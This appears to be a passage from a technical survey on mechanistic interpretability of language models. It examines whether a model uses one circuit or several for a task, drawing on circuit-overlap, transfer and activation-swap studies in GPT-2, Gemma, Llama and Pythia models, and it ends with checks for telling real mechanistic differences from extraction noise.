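The study used two Python tasks. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the other, it has to predict what follows "else" or "elif". The study built a circuit for each prompt from about 5.2 per cent of the edges and averaged the overlap between the circuits for prompts from different templates.

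| Model | Overlap, quotation marks | Overlap, "else" and "elif" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Sparse, 14.8 million nonzero weights | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Sparse, 3.7 million nonzero weights | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Sparse, 0.9 million nonzero weights | 0.34 | 0.45 |

The sparse model whose performance is closest to the ordinary model's has 3.7 million nonzero weights out of 110 million, and its circuits overlap no more than the ordinary model's do. Among the sparse models, overlap rises as the number of nonzero weights falls. But overlap between circuits for the two different tasks also rises, by about as much as it does for quotation marks. The overlap may therefore rise just because the sparsest models have fewer components for circuits to use. In models with 3.7 million nonzero weights, forcing most activations to zero as well made the templates' circuits less similar.

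These results give no reason to expect that sparsity solves the problem, though they don't rule it out. All the circuits were almost perfectly faithful at this size, so they probably contained many edges that the model didn't need, and differences among those edges would lower the overlap. Wu and colleagues also measured only overlap, so the circuits for two templates might still have worked on each other's prompts.

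Some researchers see the use of several circuits for one task as a sign of limited intelligence, since a model that had found a shorter description of the task would need only one. This is speculative, because a model might gain accuracy by handling common phrasings separately, and the simplest circuit isn't necessarily the most accurate.

### Defining a task by its circuit

Researchers normally group prompts into a task if a person would treat them as the same problem. Wu and colleagues propose defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. Similarly, Rai and colleagues want to define a circuit's scope by the prompts that rely on the same computation. The advantage is that a claim about a circuit would then cover only prompts on which the circuit works.

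If a task is defined as the set of prompts that share a circuit, the claim that the circuit explains the task becomes circular. Every task then has exactly one circuit, whatever the model does. When a circuit fails on a new template, one can say that the template belongs to a different task, so no result could count against the claim.

Avoiding this requires forming the groups with one kind of evidence and testing them with another. Rai and colleagues did this by clustering prompts by their edge scores and then running each cluster's circuit on other prompts. A rule based on the prompt's text, like the one suggested for those clusters, would allow a stricter test, because the claim that a new prompt belongs to a group could then be tested and found false.

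The definition also assumes that "engages the same circuit" divides prompts into separate sets, but the transfer results suggest that it often doesn't. In 86 of the 136 pairs, one circuit works on both variants and the other works on only one, so whether the variants count as engaging the same circuit depends on which circuit one starts with. In entity binding, the circuits change gradually with position, so neighbouring positions have similar circuits but the two ends do not. Any boundary between positions would be arbitrary. The choice of $\alpha$, which determines how many kinds of addition Gemma-2 2B is counted as having, would be arbitrary too.

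Franco and colleagues avoid the circularity by keeping the human definition of the task and grouping its prompts into families with similar circuits. Someone could then refute the claim that GPT-2 small handles IOI with two families of circuits by finding a third family or by showing that one circuit works for both. Grouping the prompts still requires a cutoff for similarity, and families based on similar edges might not match what the circuits can do. But keeping the human definition leaves open how many circuits a task has, which Wu and colleagues' definition fixes in advance.

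## How the answer depends on the size of the parts examined

The number of circuits a task seems to have also depends on what researchers count as a part. When Nainani and colleagues repeated the receiver's name in IOI prompts, GPT-2 small kept using the same 26 heads. Researchers see a small change only if they compare edges, because the circuits for the new prompts contain a few extra edges and have edge overlaps of 0.92 and 0.85 with the original.

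Prompts can also differ in the signals that pass between the same heads. Franco and colleagues found that Gemma-2 2B, like mGPT, uses similar components for IOI prompts in different languages. When they also compared the signals, the circuits of Gemma-2 2B grouped by language.

Single neurons can vary even more. Nikankin and colleagues found that roughly 45 per cent of the important neurons for each arithmetic operator are unique to it, so they treated the four operators as separate circuits when they looked at neurons.

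### One block, different neurons

This example uses a small network with one attention head and one MLP block of four neurons. The table lists how much each part adds to the logit difference on two prompts.

| Part | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head | 1 | 1 |
| MLP block | 3 | 3 |
| Neuron 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Neuron 4 | 0 | 1 |

The block's score is the sum of its neurons' scores. Scoring heads and blocks gives the same circuit for both prompts, an overlap of 1, but scoring neurons gives neurons 1 and 2 on prompt A and neurons 3 and 4 on prompt B, an overlap of 0. Both results are correct. In the terms used for labeled graphs, the block's outgoing edge is active on both prompts, but splitting the block reveals edges that are active on one prompt and idle on the other.

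Ablation gives the same contrast. Disabling the block lowers the logit difference by 3 on both prompts, while disabling neurons 1 and 2 lowers it by 3 on prompt A and not at all on prompt B. If the prompts came from different tasks, the block would seem to serve both tasks and neurons 1 and 2 only prompt A's task.

### How often parts recur within a task

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this contrast in five models: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, the instruction-tuned versions of both, and Qwen3 4B. The six tasks were two-digit addition, logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", IOI, and three sets of multiple-choice questions: one about the colours of objects in a passage, and two from science exams (ARC Easy and the harder ARC Challenge).

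For each of 1,000 prompts per task, every node was scored and the top 10 per cent formed that prompt's circuit. The nodes were attention heads and MLP blocks (components) in one analysis and single MLP neurons in the other. The models have 234 to 1,188 components and 229,376 to 350,208 neurons, so a prompt's circuit contained 24 to 119 components or about 23,000 to 35,000 neurons.

They then built a consensus circuit for each task from the nodes that recur across its prompts:

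$$S_P = \left\{ c : \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{c \in C_i\} \ge P \right\}$$

Here $C_i$ is the circuit for prompt $i$, $n$ is the number of prompts, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if node $c$ is in that circuit and 0 otherwise. With $P$ = 50%, the consensus circuit contains every node that appears in at least half of the prompt-level circuits. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that the consensus circuit covers:

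$$\text{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

They scored the nodes with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP), which computes gradients with the gates frozen, as Arora and colleagues do. The table gives the median reuse at $P$ = 50% over all models and tasks, and a measure of specificity explained below.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
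|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean specificity gap, in percentage points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

So the heads and blocks in a prompt's circuit mostly recur across the task, but the neurons mostly don't. A stricter consensus lowers both figures. Mean reuse under EAP-IG falls to 38.5% if a component has to appear in every prompt's circuit, and neuron reuse is practically zero once $P$ reaches 85%.

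The figure for components is high partly because there are so few of them. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks, and they make up nearly all of the 24 components in each circuit that EAP-IG finds. Any two selections of 24 blocks from 26 share at least 22. This can't be the whole explanation, because heads recur in the larger models too. In Qwen3 4B, a prompt's addition circuit contains about 84 heads, and about 65 heads appear in at least half of these circuits.

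The low figure for neurons partly reflects the cutoff. Suppose each prompt's circuit consists of a random 40 per cent of a common pool of neurons. Any two circuits then share about 40 per cent of their neurons, yet reuse at $P$ = 50% is zero because no neuron reaches the cutoff. In the example with four neurons, if half of a task's prompts were like A and half like B, reuse would be 100 per cent at $P$ = 50% and zero at any higher $P$.

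A top-10-per-cent circuit also includes many neurons that hardly matter. On subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues reached nearly perfect faithfulness with about 200 neurons. If a few hundred neurons account for most of the model's output on a prompt, the ranking of the other 20,000 or more in the circuit may be largely noise. Neuron reuse stayed far below component reuse even when Li and Subramani kept only the top 1 per cent, which is still at least 2,300 neurons per prompt.

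The few neurons that recur are important. Li and Subramani disabled each consensus circuit and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from disabling the same number of random nodes of the same types. With EAP-IG, the extra drop averaged 49 per cent of the original accuracy for neurons and 56 per cent for components.

### Which circuits belong to one task

To measure specificity, Li and Subramani disabled the consensus circuit of one task at a time and measured how much accuracy fell on all six tasks. The specificity gap is the drop on a task from disabling its own circuit, minus the average drop on that task from disabling each of the other five circuits. For components under EAP-IG, the average gap is 0.7 percentage points, so disabling the circuit for science questions harms addition about as much as disabling the circuit for addition. For neurons, the average gap is 29.4 points. Replacing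 activations with averages instead of zeros gave similar results.

This is because the same large MLP blocks recur in every task. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits share 17 components, 14 of which are MLP blocks. The circuits of two different tasks overlap by 0.56 on average under EAP-IG. At the neuron level, the overlap is at most 0.19 for any two tasks except the two sets of science questions, where it is between 0.35 and 0.56.

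The three shared heads in Llama 3.2 3B also seem to have general roles. One sends 76 per cent of its attention to the token that marks the beginning of the text, which is common in heads that contribute little on a given prompt. Another attends to whatever the task is about: the digits in addition, the truth values in logical expressions and the names in IOI.

A gap near zero is weaker evidence when a circuit takes up most of the model. In Gemma 2 2B, the consensus circuit for addition consists of 24 of the 26 MLP blocks. Disabling that many blocks would probably ruin the model's performance on any task, whatever the blocks do. When the circuit included only the top 1 per cent of components, it was specific to addition in most models. Some components therefore seem to matter more for one task than for others, but a circuit that includes most of the model can't isolate them.

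These results cast doubt on the usual interpretation of shared components. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compares the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium with the circuit for a task about coloured objects, and cites their high overlap as support for general-purpose reuse. Li and Subramani, who report that the two circuits share 78 per cent of their attention heads, object that overlap alone can't distinguish a shared algorithm from parts that every task needs. The objection is weaker here because the 2023 paper also reports that interventions on the shared heads had the effects expected from the IOI circuit.

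### Different mechanisms or different words

A model can use different neurons on two prompts because it computes the answers differently, or only because the prompts contain different words and facts. Li and Subramani's reuse figures don't distinguish between these explanations, since the prompts within each task differ in content.

Work on factual recall suggests that content matters a lot. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) identifies neurons for individual facts. Their average activation was 0.485 on prompts that express the fact and close to zero on two groups of control prompts. Some of the prompts that activated them least named the same two things without stating the relation between them. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) reports that such neurons can vary considerably from fact to fact. But for one fact,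 "The capital of France is" and "The capital city of France is" both scored high on the same 26 neurons. Other sentences that led the model to predict "Paris" scored lower, so these neurons don't respond only to the predicted next word.

A model can also answer a question using both neurons for the question's particular facts and neurons for that type of question. Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. From the 257 neurons with high attribution scores, they picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into groups. Seven belong to groups for Dallas, Texas or the answer "Austin", and the other 16 belong to groups for capitals, states and saying the name of a capital.

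Suppose a question about another city used the same 16 general neurons and seven new ones. The two circuits would overlap by only 16/30, or 0.53, even though the model took the same steps from city to state to capital. There is some evidence that the general neurons are general. Changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 such questions. Arora and colleagues tested only this neuron across the questions, so the other 15 may be less general than their descriptions suggest.

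*On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) describes neurons that respond to a relation, such as who someone's mother is, rather than to the people or things it connects. Prompts for different relations had almost no names in common, which the paper presents as evidence that names don't explain the result. But a neuron that responds to a type of thing, such as companies, might still look specific to a relation that involves only companies.

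If content is the main reason for low reuse, the same neurons should recur in a task whose prompts all need the same information. Subject-verb agreement is such a task, because the model only has to carry forward whether the subject is singular or plural. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found that 18 neurons and one attention head perform most of this computation in Pythia-1B. Ten neurons in the earlier layers strengthen the signal at the subject, the head carries it to the end of the phrase, and eight neurons in the last layers use it to make a verb form more or less likely.

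The circuit was found on phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". Giving the circuit's parts their activations from the matching phrase with "key" shifted the model's preference between "is" and "are" 83 per cent as far as changing the subject itself did. The figure was between 78 and 89 per cent on three other sentence types and 82 per cent on 80 natural sentences from Wikipedia. Within the head, a single direction out of 256 accounted for nearly all of the effect. The circuit failed on templates with an added adverb.

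These figures don't show that each prompt has the same highest-scoring neurons, because they are averages and Yao and colleagues chose the neurons partly by hand. But the result is compatible with very low reuse. A top-10-per-cent circuit in Pythia-1B would contain about 13,000 neurons. If the 18 neurons were the only ones that recurred, reuse would be about 0.1 per cent, even though the model handled agreement the same way on every prompt.

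Smaller units don't always vary more than larger ones. Yao and colleagues also compared versions of Pythia-1B saved during training. Two heads in layer 15 carried the signal early on, and a head in layer 13 later took over as the main route. Many of the neurons stayed the same and changed only the head they wrote to. All 21 of the neurons that mattered most at the subject at step 18,000 were already in the set of 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in the set at the end of training.

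One could separate content from mechanism more directly by changing the names while keeping the template fixed, then changing the template while keeping the names fixed, and measuring how much the neurons depend on each. The test would need a circuit smaller than the top 10 per cent, because otherwise unimportant neurons would dominate the comparison.

### Learned features

Neurons may be poor units for describing circuits because a single neuron can help represent several unrelated concepts. Some researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rebuilds a model's activations from a large set of learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. If these features matched the concepts the model uses, circuits made of them might be consistent within a task and specific to it.

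Li and Subramani tried this on Gemma 2 2B with publicly available SAEs. They used EAP-IG to rank the features whose activation differed between the clean and corrupted prompts, and kept the top 10 per cent. Average reuse was 17.3 per cent, compared with 9.4 per cent for neurons. For components, reuse was at least 91 per cent on every task. Most of the gain over neurons came from addition, where reuse rose from 4 to 41 per cent. The features were about as specific as neurons, and their consensus circuits contained about a tenth as many units. SAEs with four times as many features gave similar results on the three tasks Li and Subramani checked.

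On the IOI task, disabling the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the prompts left accuracy at 100 per cent. But disabling each prompt's own top 10 per cent of features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, making the name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

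The second half of that conclusion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. A prompt's own circuit contained at least 1,000 features, so removing it took out far more of the model than removing the shared set did. The claim about the template is harder to accept, because the corrupted prompts kept the template. A feature that represented only the template should have had almost the same activation on the original and corrupted prompts, and therefore a score near zero. The shared features may instead represent something like which of the two names is repeated.

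These results are preliminary and come from one model, and the SAEs reconstruct its activations imperfectly. So far, the results give no reason to expect that studying learned features would settle whether two prompts use the same circuit.

### Naming the unit

Even "neuron" can mean either a hidden activation in an MLP block or an entry of the output that the block mixes from those activations for the residual stream. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software package for finding circuits, scores output entries by default but can score hidden activations instead. In their work on agreement, Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output entries. Li and Subramani also use hidden activations, so their figures for neurons may not hold for output entries.

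The answer can depend as much on the rule for choosing parts as on the unit. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared an ordinary transformer with a weight-sparse one trained on the same task, predicting the next step of a proof. The two models' circuits overlapped heavily when Sheng and Fu compared the ten highest-ranked attention heads, but the overlap was low, and sometimes close to chance, when they compared groups of connections in the same circuits.

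Much of the overlap in heads came from ties. Suppose 100 heads have the same score and only ten can be selected. If the software always takes the first ten on its list, it picks the same heads in both models, and the overlap is 1. If it picks at random, the two sets share one head on average, and the overlap is about 0.05. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap in heads fell sharply. They compared two models, but the same problem could arise when comparing two prompts.

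The answer also depends on the scoring method. In Li and Subramani's experiments, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average component overlap of only 0.23, compared with 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. Components recurred more than neurons under both methods, but the recurring components were largely different.

Researchers who claim that two prompts use the same circuit, or different ones, have to specify the unit they compared, such as attention heads or neurons, and preferably also the scoring method and the size of the circuit. For instance, Nainani and colleagues' results don't show whether GPT-2 small uses the same neurons when the receiver's name is repeated, because they studied a circuit made up only of attention heads.

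## When different circuits carry out the same computation

Even when researchers fix the unit, the scoring method and the circuit size, they may find different circuits for prompts that the model handles in the same way. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by varying how common the words in the prompt were, which shouldn't require a different computation. The circuits they found looked specialised for rare or common words, but most also worked on the prompts used to find the others. The researchers call this "phantom specialization".

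### Copying rare and common words

In their task, literal sequence copying, the model reads five random words, a sixth word, ten more words and then the first five again. It then has to predict the sixth word. In a shortened version, it would read "lamp river coat stone chair lamp river" and continue with "coat". For the corrupted prompt, they replaced the repeated words with other random words, so there was nothing left to copy.

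They counted how often each word occurs in the Pythia models' training text and sorted the words into four frequency bands. A word in the middle of the lowest band occurs about twice per million tokens, and one in the middle of the highest band about 100 times. Each band had 703 lowercase words with the same mix of lengths. A fifth condition, the control, mixed words from all four bands and favoured the common ones.

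The study covered five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model and condition, the researchers made three separate sets of prompts and ran ACDC on each, which gave 75 circuits. The four larger models answered at least 92.9 per cent of the prompts correctly in every band. Pythia-70M answered only 30 to 67 per cent correctly, so its results are harder to interpret.

| Model | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
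|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Word frequency accounts for very little of the difference between circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different frequency bands overlap by 0.37, while two circuits from the same band overlap by only 0.385. The gap between the two overlap columns is statistically reliable in every model, so word frequency does affect which edges ACDC selects. But someone who extracted only one circuit per band would have no same-band overlap to compare with, and might conclude from the 0.37 that the model handles rare and common words differently.

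### How well the circuits transfer

On average, a circuit loses only one to three percentage points of accuracy on other conditions. To find out which edges matter, Bayat Makou and colleagues defined a universal core, made up of the edges that appear in the circuits for all five conditions. In Pythia-1.4B, this core contains about 27 per cent of a circuit's edges and reaches an accuracy of about 12 per cent by itself. They then added the edges they call band-specific and compared the gain on the circuit's own condition with the gain on the others:

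$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on its own condition}}$$

In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rose by 75.6 points on the circuit's own condition and by 73.3 on the other conditions, an efficiency of 97 per cent. The lowest efficiency was 81 per cent, in Pythia-70M. The same number of random edges raised accuracy by only one to three points.

The paper defines band-specific edges as those found in only one condition, but the gains don't fit this definition. In every model, the gain equals the difference between the core and the complete circuit, so the researchers seem to have added all the edges outside the core, including many that several conditions share. If so, this test largely repeats the table's comparison of whole circuits.

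In a separate analysis, edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99 per cent of the gap in the four larger models, while edges unique to one condition added almost nothing. About 90 per cent of the unique edges also appeared in only one of the three runs, so most of them are probably noise.

The averages don't show that, in Pythia-1.4B, circuits for common words could not fully replace those for rare words. Circuits from the two more common bands were 72 per cent accurate on the two rarer bands, compared with 83 per cent for the rarer bands' own circuits. Circuits from the rarer bands were 92 per cent accurate on the more common bands, slightly better than those bands' own circuits, which averaged 91 per cent. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the rare-word circuits in this model have about a fifth more edges. That is plausible, and comparing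 circuits of equal size would test it.

A second comparison has the same problem. The researchers removed the ten middle words from the prompts and found new circuits in Pythia-160M. They report a transfer efficiency of 96.7 per cent between short and long prompts, but here they divided each circuit's accuracy on the other kind of prompt by its accuracy on the kind it was found on. Transfer was good only from long prompts to short ones. The long-prompt circuit did better on short prompts than the short-prompt circuit did, but the short-prompt circuit was 80 per cent accurate on long prompts, compared with 92 per cent for the long-prompt circuit.

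### Swapping activations between bands

Transfer tests compare what circuits can do. Bayat Makou and colleagues instead compared the model's internal states by running it on two prompts and copying the residual stream at the last position from one run into the other. If the model represented rare and common words in incompatible ways, later layers couldn't use a state copied from another frequency band.

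In the four larger models, the copied state produced the answer to the prompt it came from at least 94 per cent of the time. Whether the two prompts came from the same band changed this rate by at most 0.4 percentage points. Copying at the first three layers never had this effect, so the result depends on what the model has computed by the layer where the state is copied.

However, these figures come from the layer where copying worked best, which was always a late one (layer 21 of 24 in Pythia-1.4B, for example). By then the residual stream probably already contains the answer, and two different mechanisms could both have written it there. The swap therefore shows that the bands share a format for the answer, but is weaker evidence that they share the steps leading to it. Swapping the outputs of earlier heads would test those steps more directly.

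The heads in the core provide some of the missing evidence. Transformers usually copy a sequence with two kinds of heads. Previous-token heads record which word came before each word, and induction heads use this record to find what followed the current word last time. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads that attend from the last position to the answer belong to the universal core. Heads that attend mostly to the start-of-text token don't help with copying, and they are rarer in the core than outside it.

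Frequency did have one effect inside the models. They settled on common words about 61 to 72 per cent of the way through their layers, and on rare words 78 to 90 per cent of the way through. Bayat Makou and colleagues don't know why. The same circuit may need more layers to reach a clear answer for rare words.

### Why pruning selects different edges

ACDC deletes edges one at a time, and each deletion affects how much the remaining edges matter. Suppose a model has two routes, R and S, either of which is enough to produce the answer, and ACDC deletes any edge whose removal shifts the predictions by less than 0.001.

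| | Shift when R is deleted | Shift when S is deleted | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sample of prompts | 0.0009, so R goes | 0.4, so S stays | S |
| Second sample of prompts | 0.0011, so R stays | 0.0008, so S goes | R |

The two circuits share no edges, although the model ran both routes on every prompt. A tiny difference between the samples determined which route each circuit included, and a change in word frequency could easily cause such a difference.

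If this explanation is right, the edges that vary should be of borderline importance. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked this by ranking all the edges with EAP-IG. Between 59 and 84 per cent of the edges unique to one condition ranked too low to enter a circuit of the same size, compared with 20 to 32 per cent of the core edges.

They distinguish three reasons why circuits might vary: the method is unstable, several small subgraphs are equally good, or the model contains several independent routes to the answer. They think their evidence directly supports the first two but is only compatible with the third. Completely separate routes seem unlikely for this task, because removing any one of the 75 circuits lowered accuracy to practically zero, and a second complete route outside the circuit would have kept the model working. The alternatives probably branch off from steps the model needs.

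*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines strong circuit non-uniqueness as the case where two circuits for a task are both faithful within a chosen tolerance but share few edges. It also argues that a circuit faithful on a set of prompts is faithful on any subset of them. That holds if the circuit stays close to the model on every prompt, but not if it does so only on average. Two circuits could therefore both be faithful on average but fail on different prompts, and then they wouldn't be interchangeable.

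Researchers can best establish that a circuit is not unique when the network is small enough to search completely. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a study in which researchers enumerated the possible circuits in small networks trained on Boolean functions and found many that made no errors. The number of such circuits grew rapidly with the size of the network.

### Keeping single edges or whole components

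A circuit's score also depends on which edges keep their clean activations during the test. Edge-level evaluation keeps them only on the selected edges, while source-level evaluation keeps them on every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. If a head has 100 outgoing edges and three are in the circuit, source-level evaluation would keep clean activations on all 100.

In Pythia-1.4B, the universal core was about 12 per cent accurate when Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only its own edges. When they kept every outgoing edge of its components (source-level evaluation), accuracy rose by 85 percentage points, to about 97 per cent. The complete circuit scored 88 per cent at edge level, even though it contains many more edges than the core. The increase was smallest in Pythia-70M, at 22 points. These figures are for the core, so they don't measure how much source-level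 evaluation would inflate a complete circuit's score.

Source-level evaluation can also make a transfer test too easy to pass. Two circuits with the same components but no shared edges would get identical scores on every prompt, so the test couldn't detect differences in how those components are connected. A circuit might then seem to transfer only because the researcher restored connections it doesn't contain.

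### A network with two real rules

A test that finds no difference is informative only if it would have detected a real one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where a cue at the start of the prompt determined which rule applied. Under one cue, the model had to find a given token earlier in the prompt and answer with the token after it. Under the other, it had to answer from a fixed table memorised during training. The rest of the prompt could be identical under both cues.

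Seven of the ten models learned both rules. The researchers checked whether the rules used different parts of the network by disabling either the attention heads or the MLP blocks in the last three of the four layers. In six models, disabling the heads impaired copying but not recall of the memorised table, and disabling the MLP blocks had the opposite effect. The researchers ran the full set of extraction and transfer tests on these six models.

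| | Same rule | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Average overlap | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy on the other prompts | nearly 100% | 58% |

Circuits of these sizes would overlap by 0.14 by chance, so the two rules share very little of their circuitry. The 58 per cent is also close to guessing, because each test offered a choice between the two rules' answers. Adding one rule's specific edges to the shared core did not help with the other rule. Transfer efficiency was about −6 per cent, but it was at least 81 per cent on the copying task.

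The extraction and transfer tests can therefore detect two mechanisms when one relies on attention and the other on MLP blocks. That difference is large, and the researchers included only models that had already shown it. Two mechanisms in a pretrained model might share most of their heads and differ in a few connections, and the control doesn't show that the tests could tell them apart.

### Agreement, and effects too small to detect

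Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement, using prompts such as "The curtains near the scaffold", which should continue with "are". They extracted another 75 circuits but based the main comparison on the only three frequency bands in which they could match word length.

Transfer efficiency was 94 to 99 per cent. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions reached, on average, 99.6 to 103.8 per cent of the complete circuits' accuracy. Circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as circuits from repeated runs on one band, so there was also less structural difference to explain in this task. Rare-word circuits weren't consistently larger, and in four of the five models the circuits for more common words now transferred better. This fits the view that the asymmetry on the copying task came from circuit size. The researchers didn't repeat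 the activation swaps.

Neither experiment can rule out small effects. On the copying task, the transfer test had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an own-band advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. These figures are approximate because the calculation treats comparisons that share circuits as independent.

The test detected an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that it is a by-product of patching, since it nearly disappears when they set the ablated activations to zero. But zeroing also reduced the three largest models to near-chance performance, which left little room for an advantage. When they used average activations instead, the advantage was no longer statistically significant, but in those three models it was larger than in the original test, rising from 2.8 to 6.9 points in Pythia-1B. Frequency may therefore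 still have a small real effect. On agreement, only Pythia-410M showed a significant advantage, of 1.9 points.

These tests would also miss some kinds of specialisation. ACDC keeps or deletes an edge at all token positions together, so if two bands used the same edge at different positions, their circuits would look identical and transfer perfectly. The same would happen if the bands used different features inside one component.

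### Resampling, paraphrases and settings

Like ACDC, EAP-IG finds circuits that vary. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much these circuits change when the prompts or settings change. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on IOI, agreement and the task with years.

| Change to the prompts | Average overlap | Prompts on which the circuit and the model disagree |
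|---|---|---|
| Resampling one dataset with replacement | 0.56 | 44% |
| Generating new datasets | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing the prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Resampling with replacement repeats some prompts and drops others. This should disturb a circuit less than drawing entirely new prompts, so the rows probably differ in other ways too. The researchers took some prompts from an existing dataset and others from a generator, and the paraphrases don't include the agreement task. Still, the figures show that an overlap well below 1 is normal when the task hasn't changed.

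Méloux and colleagues found an overlap of 0.80 between the circuits for paraphrased datasets, while Wu and colleagues found groups of agreement templates with almost no shared edges. Both results can be true because Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, and Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts. If each dataset contains a similar mix of wordings, the averages can agree even though the circuits for individual wordings don't.

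The choice of settings can matter even more. Méloux and colleagues ran seven combinations of scoring method, averaging rule and type of ablation on the same prompts, and compared each resulting circuit with the most typical one. For IOI in the instruction-tuned Llama model, the lowest overlap was 0.071, between a circuit of nine edges and one of six that had only one edge in common. These circuits reveal little about the model, though, because each of the seven gave a different answer from the model on at least 69 per cent of the prompts.

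The task with years is a better example. Two settings gave circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared only three edges (an overlap of 0.086), yet each circuit agreed with the full model on about 80 per cent of the prompts. A researcher who used a different setting for each of two templates could have mistaken the effect of the settings for a difference in mechanism.

Better scoring removes some of this variation. In four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, CEAP's circuits were at least as stable under resampling as EAP-IG's, and about as faithful. Wu and colleagues compared the methods on one template at a time, and they show the improvement in graphs without giving an overall number. CEAP can't remove variation that comes from redundant routes, because even perfect scores may leave several routes equally good.

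### Which evidence of real differences survives

Low edge overlap alone does not show that a model uses different mechanisms, because it can also come from a new sample of prompts, a different setting or a choice between redundant routes. Within each Pythia model, Bayat Makou and colleagues found almost no correlation between how much two circuits overlap and how well they transfer.

High overlap between circuits is also weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Li and Subramani found identical EAP-IG circuits for IOI and logical expressions in the Gemma 2 models when they compared whole heads and MLP blocks.

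Failure to transfer in both directions is much stronger evidence. If the model had two redundant routes and each circuit kept a different one, both circuits would work on both sets of prompts, so redundancy alone can't explain why neither circuit works on the other's prompts. Rai and colleagues found this two-way failure in only seven of their 136 pairs of prompt sets, most clearly for IOI prompts with names and with labels. The remaining alternative explanations are that the circuits are poor or that the two sets used different kinds of corruption.

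Failure in only one direction is weaker evidence. The common-word circuits in Pythia-1.4B fell 11 points short on rare words, perhaps only because they are smaller. A circuit found on easy prompts may omit edges that matter only on harder ones.

The opposing signals that Franco and colleagues traced into one name mover head in GPT-2 small also remain good evidence, because a choice between redundant edges wouldn't normally reverse the total signal. The two name orders involve different mechanisms if "mechanism" includes how the head finds the name, but not if it means only what the head does after finding it.

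The template groups found by Wu and colleagues are an intermediate case. Unstable scores can't easily explain them, but a template could still bias the choice between redundant routes the same way every time. Ruling that out would require a full transfer test between the groups.

### Checks for a real difference

A researcher who finds different circuits in two contexts can rule out the simpler explanations in this order:

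1. **Repeat the extraction within each context.** Use new prompts but the same settings, and compare the overlap between contexts with the overlap between repeats. If the two are about equal, the context explains little of the difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three runs, and five for models with a billion parameters or more. This can be expensive, since their 75 copying circuits took about 736 hours of GPU time, including the search for suitable thresholds. Keeping only the edges that appear in most runs gives a more stable circuit.

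2. **Run each circuit on the other context's prompts.** Test in both directions, keep only the selected edges, and compare the result with the score of that context's own circuit. The circuits should be about the same size and should each work well on new prompts from their own context. If both transfer, there is no evidence of separate mechanisms at this level of detail.

3. **Swap internal activations between the contexts.** Start with the outputs of components that do intermediate steps, because the final layers may already contain the answer. The two prompts need different answers, so that the output shows which prompt the copied activation came from. If swaps work within a context but fail between contexts, the model probably represents that step differently. Successful swaps show only that the contexts share a format at that point.

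4. **Run the same tests on a known difference.** Train or choose a model that uses two mechanisms, confirm this by some other method, and check that the tests can tell them apart. The known difference should be about as subtle as the suspected one. A control with two unrelated mechanisms can't show that the tests would notice a few rerouted edges.
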